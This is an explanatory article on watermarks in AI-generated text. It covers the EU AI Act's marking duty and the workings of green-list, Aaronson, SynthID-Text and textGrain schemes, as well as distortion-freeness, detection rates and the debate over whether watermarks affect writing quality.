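# Watermarks in AI-generated text: how reliable they are, and who should answer for synthetic text

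## What a machine-readable mark on text is

A machine-readable mark on text is a signal that lets software recognise the text as AI-generated. The usual mark for chatbots is a watermark, which is a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words. Readers cannot see the pattern, but software can test for it using a secret number called the key. Google has marked text from its Gemini chatbot this way since 2024. Anthropic began doing so with the Claude models it released after 2 August 2026, and OpenAI announced its own scheme that October.

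Article 50 of the EU AI Act took effect in August, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026). It obliges providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market under their own names, to mark their systems' output so that software can detect it. Systems already on sale had until 2 December 2026. The duty concerns provenance, which means where a text came from and what happened to it on the way. It does not address whether the text is true or who is responsible for it.

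### How a language model writes

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary, and 200 tokens come to about 150 English words. At each step, the model processes all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Because the draw is random, the same question asked twice usually gets differently worded answers. Most text watermarks act at this draw.

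The number of plausible next words varies a great deal. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and…". A model would hardly ever continue with "sugary", but "overcast" and "grey" are both plausible. It matters little which of them appears, and a random number decides. After "2 + 2 =" there is only one good continuation, so no random choice is needed.

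The measure of this freedom is entropy. If the possible next tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy of the step is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

and the unit is the bit. Suppose, for illustration, that "overcast" and "grey" each had a probability of one half: the entropy would be 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. If "4" had a probability of 0.99 and some other token the remaining 0.01, it would be about 0.08 bits. A pattern in the choices can exist only where the model has choices, so a watermark is strong in high-entropy text and faint or absent in the rest.

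How predictable a word is depends on the text around it. Anthropic points out that in an essay on *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the right continuation of "2 + 2 =" is "5", and it is just as certain as "4" would be elsewhere. Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, ranked kinds of text by how much freedom they leave in the wording. A children's story is easy to watermark because there are so many ways to write one. Working code and mathematics homework are harder, and a recital of the Declaration of Independence is impossible because it has only one correct wording. The task also affects how much of the text can be watermarked. If someone asks Claude to correct only the grammar of a letter, only the few corrections can carry the watermark. If someone asks for a translation of the same letter, Claude chooses every word, so the translation carries the mark throughout even though the ideas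 are the letter-writer's.

### What people call a watermark

People use the word "watermark" for several different devices and confuse watermarks with a couple of others. One way to tell them apart is to imagine someone pasting a chatbot's answer into a plain-text email.

The simplest mark is a visible label. Srinivasan counts even the stock phrase "as a language model trained by OpenAI", once common in ChatGPT's answers, as a crude watermark. Anyone can delete a label from generated text or add one to text they wrote themselves. EU law requires visible labels in some cases, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) lists deepfakes and some published text among them. This duty is separate from the requirement for machine-readable marks.

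Signed metadata is far harder to fake. Metadata is information stored in a file alongside its content. Under the open standard C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the software that generates a file attaches a record of how the file was made. The record contains a hash, a short code computed from the exact content, which no longer matches if anyone changes a letter. It also contains a digital signature that only the holder of a private key can produce, so an invented record fails the signature check. According to OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), metadata is attractive for text because a signed record produces no false positives, meaning human-written texts wrongly attributed to a machine.

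But the record has to be stored somewhere. According to Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, PDF files, word-processor documents and web pages have room for it, but a stream of short chat replies does not. Copying and pasting transfers the words without the record, so there is nothing left to check in the email.

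Hidden characters are an attempt to get round this. Unicode, the standard that gives every character on a computer its number, includes zero-width characters, and a program can place a coded message made of them between the visible letters. Puccetti describes early work on carrying C2PA credentials in this way, sentence by sentence. Such characters often survive being copied into an email because they are part of the text, but a few lines of code can delete them, and they are lost when a printout is scanned. In 2025 users found invisible characters in ChatGPT's output, which OpenAI described as a by-product of training. Anthropic states that its watermark inserts none. Nemecek and colleagues note that this is one of the few assurances outsiders can test on the live product, by inspecting the text character by character, and that inspections so far support it.

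A statistical watermark is made through word choice, without adding anything to the text. When several tokens would do, the provider's software uses a key and the last few words to determine which one the model writes. Over a long passage, this leaves a pattern that a detector with the same key can find. Because the pattern consists of the words themselves, it remains when the text is copied and pasted. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* contrasts this with a file's credential, which can be lost through conversion, re-saving or a screenshot.

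The provider has to apply this kind of watermark while the model is writing, because nobody can add it to finished text. The passage must also be long enough and have enough entropy. Each detector works for only one key, so when Anthropic's detector finds nothing, a person or another company's model may have written the text. With open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, a user can delete the code that applies the watermark. For those models, researchers have tried building a signal into the model's internal numbers instead. Puccetti judges that such signals are harder to remove, although further training can do it, and that they are less effective, because detecting them generally requires longer texts.

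Two other methods leave the text unmarked. A provider can log everything its models write and search the log for passages similar to a suspect text. The email makes no difference to this search, which can still work after light rewording. But the method requires a permanent archive of users' conversations, which Puccetti finds hard to reconcile with the right to erasure in EU data protection law. Outsiders also depend on the provider to run the search.

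Style-based detectors need no help from the provider. Some are classifiers trained on large collections of human and machine text. Others use a language model to measure how predictable a passage is, since machine text tends to be more predictable than human text. These tools work as well on the email as on any other text, but their accuracy has long been in doubt. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in 2023 because of its low accuracy. Scientific American's *Tech Companies’ New Favorite Solution for the AI Content Crisis Isn’t Enough* reported on a 2023 test of twelve public tools, in which even the best identified less than 80 percent of machine text correctly. Those tools are old now, but Puccetti, writing in January 2026, still found that detectors did well on curated test sets and less well in real use.

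Style-based detectors have flagged non-native writers of English at elevated rates because a limited vocabulary looks predictable. A watermark detector tests for a key and ignores style, so it should not make this error, though it makes others.

Few of these options work for free-form text. Labels depend on people's cooperation, the text has no place to store metadata, anyone who knows about hidden characters can defeat them, and logs and style detection are not marks. The EU's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, the Commission's voluntary guide to the legal duty, published on 10 June 2026, is consistent with this. In most cases it calls for at least two layers of marking, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For free-form text one layer is enough, and another firm, Freshfields, explains that this layer must be a watermark if the text is longer than 200 tokens.

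### What the marks are for

Advocates have proposed marks for at least four purposes: letting readers know when text is AI-generated, catching people who use AI without disclosing it, tracing organised campaigns of deception or spam, and keeping generated text out of the training data for new models. A mark good enough for one purpose could be useless for another.

Filtering training data is probably the use of watermarks that best tolerates detection errors. Developers want to filter out generated text because training on it can make models worse. A developer sorting through billions of pages loses little by wrongly discarding one human-written page in a hundred, and the generated pages it misses do harm only in proportion to their number. The harder problem is that a developer holding one key can recognise only its own models' output.

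Catching undisclosed use is at the other extreme. At a 1 percent false positive rate, a detector flags ten of every 1,000 honest essays that pupils hand in. Srinivasan thought even that rate unlikely to be good enough for education. A correct detection may not settle the matter either. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* observes that a text Claude helped to phrase carries the same watermark as one Claude wrote entirely, and that neither the presence nor the absence of a watermark shows whether the author behaved badly.

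Readers who want to know whether a person wrote a text need a detector with a high detection rate, which is the share of watermarked texts it flags. If the rate is low, "no mark found" is very weak evidence that a person wrote the text, yet many readers would take it as proof. Readers also need access to a detector. In December 2026, Anthropic's was open to eligible organisations such as regulators, newsrooms and researchers, and to some business customers.

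Watermarks are of mixed use against campaigns, whose operators have every reason to remove a mark or plant one that points to somebody else. Google DeepMind (2024) conceded that its SynthID watermark was not built to stop motivated adversaries directly, though it could make malicious use harder. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, similarly told Scientific American that watermarking is like locking the front door, which helps even though a burglar can break the door down. Investigators may also be able to detect a signal across thousands of posts when it is too weak to show in one short post. Even then, the signal would point only to a model and its provider. The published version of Google's method carries no information about the user, and Anthropic gives the same assurance for Claude, so finding the person behind the posts would take other evidence.

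### From a proposal to a legal duty

The idea dates from November 2022, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working at OpenAI, proposed replacing the random choice of token with one that looks random but follows from a key. *Watermarking text in LLM outputs* reproduces the passage. Academic schemes followed in 2023, among them the University of Maryland's "red-green" method, which favours a secret half of the vocabulary. That summer, seven American companies promised the White House that they would develop ways of showing users when content is AI-generated. In August 2024 OpenAI disclosed that it had developed a text watermark, which it called highly accurate, and was still considering whether to use it, but it did not release it. Google added its SynthID-Text watermark to Gemini that year and published the method together with a test on nearly twenty million live responses.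 By the time the EU duty took effect in August 2026, about 190 organisations had signed the Code. Anthropic announced a watermark based on Google's method within days. OpenAI followed on 5 October with *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, which describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations". Its scheme, textGrain, combines the Maryland approach with Aaronson's, according to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026). Customers who build on OpenAI's models could opt in immediately, and Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reported that marking of ChatGPT text in the EU was due within weeks.

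### Two disputes

Anthropic's announcement set off an argument about whether such marks work. Some users objected that anyone could remove the watermark, others that nobody could escape it. Nemecek and colleagues, who collected the complaints, point out that these cannot both be true. A tool that promised to remove the mark gathered more than ten thousand endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. At least for the published methods, researchers can settle much of this dispute by measuring how often a detector finds the mark, how often it is wrong and how much editing defeats it.

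The other dispute is about whether marking text makes anyone answerable for it, and measurement helps less there. Anthropic says explicitly that a watermark does not change who owns a text or who is legally responsible for it. If someone publishes a false article written with Claude, the watermark points to Anthropic's model, but it does not identify the person or show that the article is false. Some critics nevertheless regard cheap synthetic text as a form of pollution and want its producers to pay for the damage. A watermark might then help to show whose model produced a text, but lawmakers or courts would still have to decide who owes what to whom.

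## How a watermark is written into text and read back

A detector can recognise watermarked text because it can recompute the random-looking numbers used to choose the words. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See, Ghaisas and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced Google's SynthID-Text, divides a watermarking scheme into three parts. A seed generator produces the numbers from the key and the preceding text. A sampling algorithm uses them to choose the next token. A scoring function later measures how closely the tokens of a finished text agree with the numbers.

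Seed generators all work in much the same way. The provider's software hashes the key together with the last few tokens, so it produces one set of numbers after "cold and" and a completely different set after "wet and". Recomputing these numbers from the finished text requires the key, but not the model or the user's prompt.

Sampling algorithms differ much more, and they determine whether the watermark changes what the model tends to write. To compare them, suppose a model has written "The weather today was cold and" and gives "overcast" a probability of 0.6 and "grey" a probability of 0.4 as the next token.

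### Green lists

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) begins with a version that is too crude to use but easy to follow. At each step, the software uses a hash of the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half, and the model may write only green tokens. Someone who does not know the lists will write a green token about half the time, so their chance of writing T green tokens in a row is about 1/2^T, or 1 in 65,536 for 16 tokens.

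The ban causes problems when a word has no substitute. After "Barack", the token "Obama" has an even chance of being red, and if it is, the model has to write something else.

The practical version makes green tokens more likely instead of banning the others. A language model first computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, and the token's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit. The software puts a share γ of the vocabulary on the green list and adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token. This multiplies each green token's weight by e^δ, and the software then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

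With δ = 2, the multiplier is about 7.4. If "overcast" is green and "grey" is red, the probability of "overcast" rises from 0.6 to 0.92. If the colours are reversed, it falls to 0.17. The probabilities of near-certain tokens change much less. If "4" has a probability of 0.99 after "2 + 2 =" and is red, while the only alternative is green, its probability drops to 0.93. But this still raises the chance of a wrong answer from 1 percent to 7 percent. The scheme leaves low-entropy text unaffected only where the model is almost completely certain.

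To test a text, the detector rebuilds the green list for each position, counts the green tokens and computes

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of tokens scored and G is the number that are green. In text without the watermark, about γT tokens should be green by chance, and the bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation of that count. For a text of 200 tokens and γ = 0.5, the expected number is 100 and the standard deviation is √50, or about 7.07. If the detector finds 130 green tokens, then z = 30/7.07 ≈ 4.2. Unmarked text would score that high about once in 100,000 times.

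Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at z = 4, which corresponds to a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000 and requires at least 129 green tokens out of 200. When they had a small open model continue news stories with δ = 2, the 200-token passages contained 159.5 green tokens on average. Most of the passages their detector missed were low-entropy, typically where the model was reproducing human-written text it had memorised.

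These probabilities assume that each token is like a separate coin toss, and repetition breaks that assumption. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that uses the full name thirty times contains thirty green tokens because of one lucky toss, even if a person wrote it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore recommend counting each repeated sequence only once. They say this can also make the detector more sensitive, since repeated phrases tend to have low entropy and carry little of the watermark.

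Green lists change how likely the model is to choose each word, and these changes do not fully average out even if the key changes often. Across many keys, only "overcast" is green a quarter of the time, and only "grey" is green another quarter. In the remaining half, both words have the same colour and the nudge cancels out. On average, the probability of "overcast" is about 0.57, compared with 0.6 without the watermark. A larger nudge (δ) makes the watermark easier to detect but moves the text further from what the model would have written.

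### Aaronson's scheme

Scott Aaronson's proposal avoids this bias. For each candidate token i, the software computes a keyed number rᵢ between 0 and 1. It then picks the token for which

rᵢ^(1/pᵢ)

is largest, where pᵢ is the model's probability for that token. Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power above 1 makes it smaller, and the rarer the token, the higher the power. A token with a probability of 0.01 has its number raised to the power of 100, so even an excellent draw of 0.95 shrinks to 0.006. An unlikely token can win only with a number extremely close to 1.

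Here are two draws for the weather sentence:

| | r for "overcast" | r for "grey" | r^(1/0.6), "overcast" | r^(1/0.4), "grey" | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.315 | 0.410 | grey |
| Draw 2 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.689 | 0.666 | overcast |

In the second draw "grey" has the higher number and still loses, because the model thought it less likely.

The rule looks arbitrary, but over many keys it gives each token exactly the probability that the model gave it. If r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that r^(1/p) stays below some value x is x^p. Now suppose that token i scores x. It wins if all the other tokens stay below x. Their probabilities add up to 1 − pᵢ, so the chance of this is x^(1 − pᵢ). The probability density of token i scoring x in the first place is pᵢ·x^(pᵢ − 1). Multiplying the two gives

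pᵢ · x^(pᵢ − 1) · x^(1 − pᵢ) = pᵢ

The powers of x cancel, so integrating over x from 0 to 1 shows that token i's overall chance of winning is pᵢ, the probability the model assigned to it.

For detection, the software recomputes r for every token in the text and adds up the scores

s = −ln(1 − r)

as Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal2*, a paper from Meta, explain. In unmarked text the numbers have nothing to do with the words, and each score averages exactly 1. A 200-token text then totals about 200, with a standard deviation of about 14. In marked text the tokens have won their places partly through high values of r, so the total is higher. The winners in the table had r = 0.70 and r = 0.80, which give scores of 1.20 and 1.61.

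A token adds more to the total score when the model was less certain to choose it. A winning token with probability 1/n scores 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n on average, which is 1.5 for a probability of one half and about 2.08 for one quarter. A token that the model was certain to write averages 1, the same as in unmarked text. If all 200 tokens came from even choices between two words, the total would be around 300, seven standard deviations above the unmarked average. Real text scores lower because it includes many near-certain tokens.

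Researchers usually call this scheme Gumbel-max, after an equivalent way of drawing random samples. It has become easy to adopt. In *Watermarking in vLLM*, Rialland, Veitner and Ruiz (2026) describe how they built it into vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google's scheme picks each token by a knockout tournament, which Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* describes step by step. For a tournament of m rounds, the software draws 2^m candidates at random from the model's probabilities, so a likely token will usually enter more than once. For each round, the software uses the key and the preceding tokens to assign every token in the vocabulary a random bit, 0 or 1. It then pairs the candidates. In each pair, a 1 beats a 0, and a coin toss decides ties. The winners are paired again and compared on their bits for the next round.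 After the last round, one candidate is left, and the model writes it.

Suppose a tournament has two rounds and four candidates: "overcast", "grey", "overcast" and "overcast". The key gives "overcast" a 1 for the first round and a 0 for the second, and gives "grey" a 1 for both. In the first match, "overcast" and "grey" tie, and "grey" wins the coin toss. The other match is between two copies of "overcast", so "overcast" advances. In the final, "grey" has a 1 and "overcast" has a 0, so the model writes "grey". If "overcast" had won the coin toss, both finalists would have been "overcast", and the model would have written that instead. The same key can therefore lead to different words, which cannot happen in Aaronson's scheme.

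The tournament also preserves the model's probabilities on average. In a single match, both candidates are "overcast" with a probability of 0.36, and exactly one is with a probability of 0.48. Over many keys, the bits favour each word equally often, so "overcast" wins half of the mixed matches. Its overall chance of winning is therefore 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.6, the same probability the model gave it. The same argument applies to the winners in each later round.

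For any one key, though, the probabilities do shift. If "overcast" has a 1 and "grey" a 0, then "overcast" wins every mixed match and its probability rises to 0.84. If the bits are reversed, it falls to 0.36. In general, one round changes the probability of a word w from p(w) to

p(w) · (1 + g(w) − q)

where g(w) is the word's bit and q is the combined probability of all words whose bit is 1. Software can apply this formula round by round without drawing any candidates. That matters for longer tournaments, since thirty rounds would need more than a billion of them.

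The detector looks up the bits of every token in the text and averages them. The average is one half for unmarked text and higher for marked text (Desyatirikov, 2026, *Watermark Claims Under Test*). Where the model was certain of a word, all the candidates were the same, so the tournament added no watermark there.

SynthID-Text has two modes. According to a summary from Nature Asia, the journal's publisher, the "distortionary" mode gives up a little quality for a stronger watermark, while the "non-distortionary" mode preserves quality. The pairwise tournament above is non-distortionary, but a tournament with three candidates per match would be distortionary. If two entries of "overcast" faced one of "grey", "overcast" should win two times in three, but when the two words' bits differ, each word is equally likely to win.

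Google compared users' ratings of marked and unmarked answers across nearly 20 million live Gemini responses. According to Anthropic, the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down did not differ significantly. The test was large enough to detect even a slight drop in satisfaction, but a user who sees only one answer cannot tell whether another would have been better, and may not notice a factual error. In a separate study, people compared marked and unmarked answers side by side and saw no difference in quality, though they too may have missed factual errors.

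### Distortion-free and undetectable watermarks

Researchers describe watermarks like these as "distortion-free". The term has an exact meaning, which Kuditipudi, Thickstun, Hashimoto and Liang set out in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*. A watermark is distortion-free if, for every prompt and every possible text,

average over keys of P(text | prompt, key) = P(text | prompt) for the unmarked model.

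Someone who receives a single watermarked answer and doesn't know the key then can't tell it from an ordinary answer.

Sander and colleagues distinguish a weaker and a stronger form of distortion-freeness. A scheme is single-token distortion-free if each token, given the text before it, keeps its probability on average. It is single-sequence distortion-free if the same is true of the whole answer. A scheme can meet the first condition but not the second because the keyed numbers depend only on the last few tokens, and short sequences of tokens often recur, especially in code and long chains of reasoning. Each time the same few tokens come up, the software gets the same numbers, which push the model towards the same continuation. To prevent this, Google's method uses repeated-context masking, which records the contexts that have already occurred in an answer and draws the next token without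 the watermark when one comes up again.

None of this guarantees variety across answers, because the definition averages over keys and a provider normally keeps using the same one. If a hundred users ask an unmarked model to finish the weather sentence, about sixty get "overcast" and forty get "grey". With the plain form of Aaronson's scheme and a single key, all hundred get the same word. Each answer is fine on its own, but a user who presses "regenerate" will see the same text again.

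Developers have several remedies. Meta's first TextSeal scheme switched at random between two keys, but the detector could not identify which key had produced each token and had to average the scores for both, which diluted the signal. Its successor, TextSeal2, merges the keys and blends the keyed numbers with fresh random noise. A setting, ρ, controls the mixture, from noise alone at ρ = 0 to keyed numbers alone at ρ = 1. Software from the French company Mistral, described in *Keyrings and TextOrca* (published on 2 December 2026), holds many sets of keys and secretly picks one for each request, so a repeated prompt will usually use different keys. Mistral's proofs of the method's guarantees have passed a computer check.

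The detector can use only the randomness that the key controls. Sander and colleagues prove that no distortion-free scheme can gain more evidence per token than the entropy it removes from the model's choice. A provider can therefore decide how much variety to give up, but it must give up some to make the watermark detectable.

"Undetectable" is a stronger promise, and the name is confusing, because the provider's own detector can still find an undetectable watermark. The term comes from Christ, Gunn and Zamir's *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*. Imagine a tester without the key who may send as many prompts as time allows, choosing each one in the light of the earlier answers, and who must then decide whether the model is watermarked. The watermark is undetectable if, for every efficient testing procedure D, the difference

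| P(D says "marked" when the model is marked) − P(D says "marked" when it is not) |

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of the key's length grows. *Entropy-Guided Watermarking for LLMs* (2025) calls the same property indistinguishability.

Since this definition allows repeated prompts, an undetectable watermark must also preserve the variety of the model's answers. The plain form of Aaronson's scheme fails this test, because a tester can ask the same question twenty times and see that the answers lack variety. Christ, Gunn and Zamir meet the definition by leaving the start of each answer unmarked. Their software waits until the opening has enough entropy that it will practically never occur again, then combines it with the key to mark the rest. Short answers therefore carry no watermark. The definition also does not require the watermark to survive editing.

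An undetectable watermark cannot make a model's answers worse in any way that a program could measure. If it did, that program could tell the marked model from the unmarked one, which the definition of undetectability rules out. Distortion-free schemes offer a similar assurance, but only for single answers.

### What is known about Claude's watermark

Anthropic states that Claude's version of SynthID-Text changes only the source of the randomness used to choose among words, which describes the non-distortionary mode. But as Desyatirikov notes, Anthropic has not disclosed how many preceding tokens the software hashes, how it manages its keys or how it handles repeated contexts. Outsiders can check Anthropic's description only by studying Claude's answers.

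In September 2026, Desyatirikov ran a published test for the presence of a watermark on Claude Fable 5.1. The model has to repeat a short sentence ending in a string of digits and then complete it with one of four words. If a watermark depends on the preceding tokens, changing the digits should shift the choice of word in the same direction whatever the rest of the sentence says. Ten initial versions of the test found no sign of a watermark.

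An experiment on an open model with a known watermark suggested a possible reason. When Desyatirikov changed the software so that its record of repeated contexts also included the user's prompt, the test stopped working. The digits had already appeared in the prompt, so the software treated them as a repeat and did not watermark the next word, which was the only one the test checked. The software still watermarked the rest of the text.

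Desyatirikov then redesigned the test so that Claude had to assemble a forty-digit number itself. The average share of Fable's most common answer varied by 0.57 depending on the last digit, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 for two Claude models that did not yet carry a watermark. The result still counted as inconclusive under the rules fixed in advance, because Fable refused 44 percent of the requests, and did so more often for some digits than for others.

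Stronger evidence came in November, after Anthropic had added Sonnet 5, one of the two comparison models, to its list of watermarked models. On identical prompts, Sonnet 5's variation rose from 0.12 to 0.47 with no refusals, and its pattern across the digits closely matched Fable's. Haiku 4.5, the other comparison model, had also been added to the list but showed no such change. An open model with no watermark produced a variation of 0.59 in the same test, so the size of the effect is weak evidence by itself. Desyatirikov considers a watermark with shared keys the most plausible explanation, mainly because of the change in Sonnet 5. If that is right, Claude's watermark is not strictly undetectable, since a patient outsider can find traces of it without the key, though not test a particular text for it.

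### What OpenAI discloses about textGrain

OpenAI disclosed the design of its scheme, textGrain, in a technical report, and *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* restates the full algorithm. The scheme's central idea is to set a limit in advance on how much the key can restrict the model's choices.

Li Xiang, the report's first author, explained the principle to a Chinese science newspaper with another weather sentence (樊, 2026, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*). Suppose a model would choose "warm" or "cold" with equal probability. Half of all keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70 percent, and the other half lower it to 30 percent. Averaged over keys, the two words remain equally likely, and either word can still occur under any one key. An even choice has 1 bit of entropy and a 70/30 choice has 0.88 bits, so each key removes about 12 percent of the entropy.

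The full algorithm does the same for a whole vocabulary. The software uses the key and the preceding tokens to sort the vocabulary at random into B blocks. It also fills a table of B rows and m columns with keyed random scores G(b, j), where each row stands for a block. It then looks for the set of probabilities π(b, j), one for each cell, that makes the average score

sum over all cells of π(b, j) · G(b, j)

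as large as possible. Each row must add up to the probability that the model gives to that block, which keeps the scheme unbiased, and each column must add up to 1/m. Finally, the information that the column provides about the block may not exceed βH, where H is the entropy of the model's choice and β, a number between 0 and 1, is the budget. In Li's example β would be about 0.12.

The key selects a column. Fresh random numbers then select a block according to the probabilities in that column, and a token within the block according to the model's probabilities. The detector rebuilds the table, finds the score of each token's cell and converts it to a number Y between 0 and 1. It then adds up −ln(1 − Y) over the text, applying Aaronson's scoring rule to cells.

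OpenAI has been less open about comparisons with other schemes. It says that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the alternatives it tested, including SynthID-Text, but Rijo found no supporting figures in the documents released in October. At the time, OpenAI planned to add details to the report within weeks and release the technology as open source. Competitors have since run their own tests. Sander and colleagues judged that textGrain detected more text at a given level of variety than any other scheme they reviewed except their own. They also found that solving for the table's probabilities added 1 to 3 milliseconds per token in their implementation. Mistral reports that its own scheme does better than textGrain and TextSeal2. Each company has an interest in the result, and the rankings depend on how a tester measures variety.

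The methods that commercial services use to generate text faster can weaken a watermark. Providers often have a small, fast model draft several tokens at a time, which the large model then accepts or replaces. In Meta's experiments, about a third of the text consisted of tokens added after the accepted drafts, and a scheme that marks these with a different key, or not at all, loses part of its signal. OpenAI's solution keeps more of the watermark but accepts about 5 percent fewer tokens in each round, which slows the model down.

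### Does a watermark make the writing worse?

The most prominent objection to Claude's watermark comes from the technology writer John Gruber in *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (Daring Fireball, 2026). He argues that a writing tool should choose the word that best serves the reader, and that a model that also has to leave a hidden pattern will sometimes choose another. He considers it unacceptable for a tool to "sacrifice an iota of clarity, coherence, meaning, quality" for a watermark.

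Anthropic answers that random numbers already determined these choices before watermarking. It compares the change to playing Monopoly with moves read from the digits of pi instead of dice. The game plays out just as it would with dice, but someone who knows pi could later work out where the moves came from.

Many readers made the same point, and some added that Gruber did not understand how language models choose words. A day later, Gruber (2026) replied in *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text* that he knew models do not always take the top-ranked word. A setting called temperature controls how often they choose a different one. At 0 the model always takes the most likely token, at 1 it picks tokens according to the probabilities it assigns them, and higher values make unlikely words more common. Text written at temperature 0 is too predictable and tends to get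 stuck. Gruber pointed out that developers add randomness to improve the prose for the reader, which a watermark does not do.

This is a fair description of why the randomness exists, but it does not show that keyed randomness serves the reader any worse. The software applies the temperature first and the watermark afterwards, so the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 in the weather example already include it. If keyed numbers select "overcast" 60 percent of the time, the prose gets the same benefit as it would from any other random numbers. Whether they do depends on the scheme, as the weather sentence shows:

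| Scheme | Probability of "overcast" with a single key | Averaged over keys |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Green list, δ = 2 | 0.17, 0.6 or 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Aaronson's scheme | 0 or 1 | 0.6 |
| SynthID-Text, one two-way round | 0.36, 0.6 or 0.84 | 0.6 |

Anthropic's reply holds for Aaronson's scheme, for the non-distortionary mode of SynthID-Text and for textGrain, provided that the software deals with repeated contexts. It does not hold for green lists or for SynthID-Text's distortionary mode, which make the model write some words more often than it otherwise would. *AI text watermarking and quality loss* (Keyvan, 2026) observes that many participants in the argument debated how to define or measure quality. That question hardly matters for a distortion-free scheme, because a single answer is just as likely to be good with the watermark as without it, however quality is defined.

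One experiment seems to contradict this. In *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, Xue (2026) gave language models questions and documents containing the answers, then compared watermarked and unwatermarked output under the same settings. Factual errors increased under all six schemes tested, including Gumbel-max and SynthID. Xue suggests that the watermark first changes occasional words, and that the changed wording then weakens the model's attention to the source document as it continues writing. Two corrections aimed at these causes removed about 90 percent of the errors while the detection rate stayed at 90 percent.

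Extra errors are unsurprising with the green-list method, which Xue also tested. They need another explanation with a distortion-free scheme, which on average cannot make a wrong token more likely than ordinary sampling does. Repeated contexts could be responsible if the software did not mask them. The choice of questions could also be responsible. Xue defines the problem as errors on questions that the unmarked model can answer correctly, and a model that got a question right once may get it wrong on a second try even without a watermark. An experimenter could check this by generating the unmarked answers twice and counting how many correct ones turn into errors. Even if the increase comes entirely from how the software handles repeated contexts, it would still matter to people who use that software.

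By contrast, Anthropic's own tests showed no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text. OpenAI's tests of its Astra model found no meaningful loss on standard benchmarks, according to 樊's report, and Mistral's found no significant difference either. Such tests can rule out a large loss but not one as small as Gruber's iota, so the mathematical argument is better evidence for the schemes it covers.

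The remaining loss is in variety. Someone who asks for the same slogan twenty times may get fewer distinct ideas than an unmarked model would have offered, although a user who reads only one answer loses nothing measurable.

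## What a detection result shows

A watermark detector computes a score for a text and flags the text if the score is above a threshold set by whoever runs the detector. A false positive is a flag on a text that does not carry the provider's watermark. A false negative, or miss, is a watermarked text that the detector does not flag. A detector with a detection rate of 80 percent misses 20 percent of watermarked texts.

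Raising the threshold reduces false positives and increases misses. The scores of unmarked texts of a given length form roughly a bell curve, and those of watermarked texts form another one, centred on a higher score. The two curves overlap, so every threshold puts some texts on the wrong side. Suppose both curves are equally wide and their centres lie 3.17 standard deviations apart. The options are then:

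| False positive rate | Threshold, in standard deviations above the unmarked average | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 94% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 80% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 53% |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 29% |

Improving both rates at once requires moving the curves further apart, with a longer text, more entropy or a stronger watermark.

### Detection rates by length and subject

The distance of 3.17 in this example reproduces a result that OpenAI published for textGrain in October 2026. Rijo reports that with the threshold set for a false positive rate of 1 percent, the detector found the watermark in about 80 percent of 200-token passages on psychology. At 400 tokens, or about 300 words, it found the watermark in about 95 percent. OpenAI described the rates as "substantially lower" for mathematics and other text that allows little choice of words, but its text gave no percentage.

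Watermarks are easier to detect in longer passages because the signal grows faster than the noise. Doubling the number of tokens doubles the signal on average, but increases the random variation in the score only by the square root of two, or about 1.41. The distance between the curves rises from 3.17 to 4.48 standard deviations, which would give a detection rate of 98 percent. OpenAI's 95 percent is a little lower, probably because some passages, such as those full of names and quotations, carry little watermark and benefit less from being doubled in length. The same arithmetic gives a detection rate of about 46 percent for 100 tokens and 23 percent for 50.

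Watermarks in low-entropy text take many more tokens to detect. If each token carries half the signal, a detector that adds up scores needs four times as many tokens to do equally well. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* proves a version of this for very long texts, measuring how much choice the model has by the chance that it writes anything other than its most likely token. When that chance halves, textGrain needs about four times as much text to remain detectable. Aaronson's scheme needs only about twice as much, provided the detector uses the scores optimally. Detectors can recover some of the loss by giving less weight to tokens that the context nearly determines, as Sander and colleagues do, but this requires a language model to estimate the entropy.

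Competitors have published higher detection rates than OpenAI. Sander and colleagues at Meta had a small open-weight model answer everyday questions in 200 tokens and set a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, a tenth of OpenAI's. SynthID-Text and textGrain each detected 89 percent of the answers, and Meta's TextSeal2 detected 91 percent. On 2 December, Mistral reported that its scheme detected 91 to 95 percent at the same false positive rate and 256 tokens.

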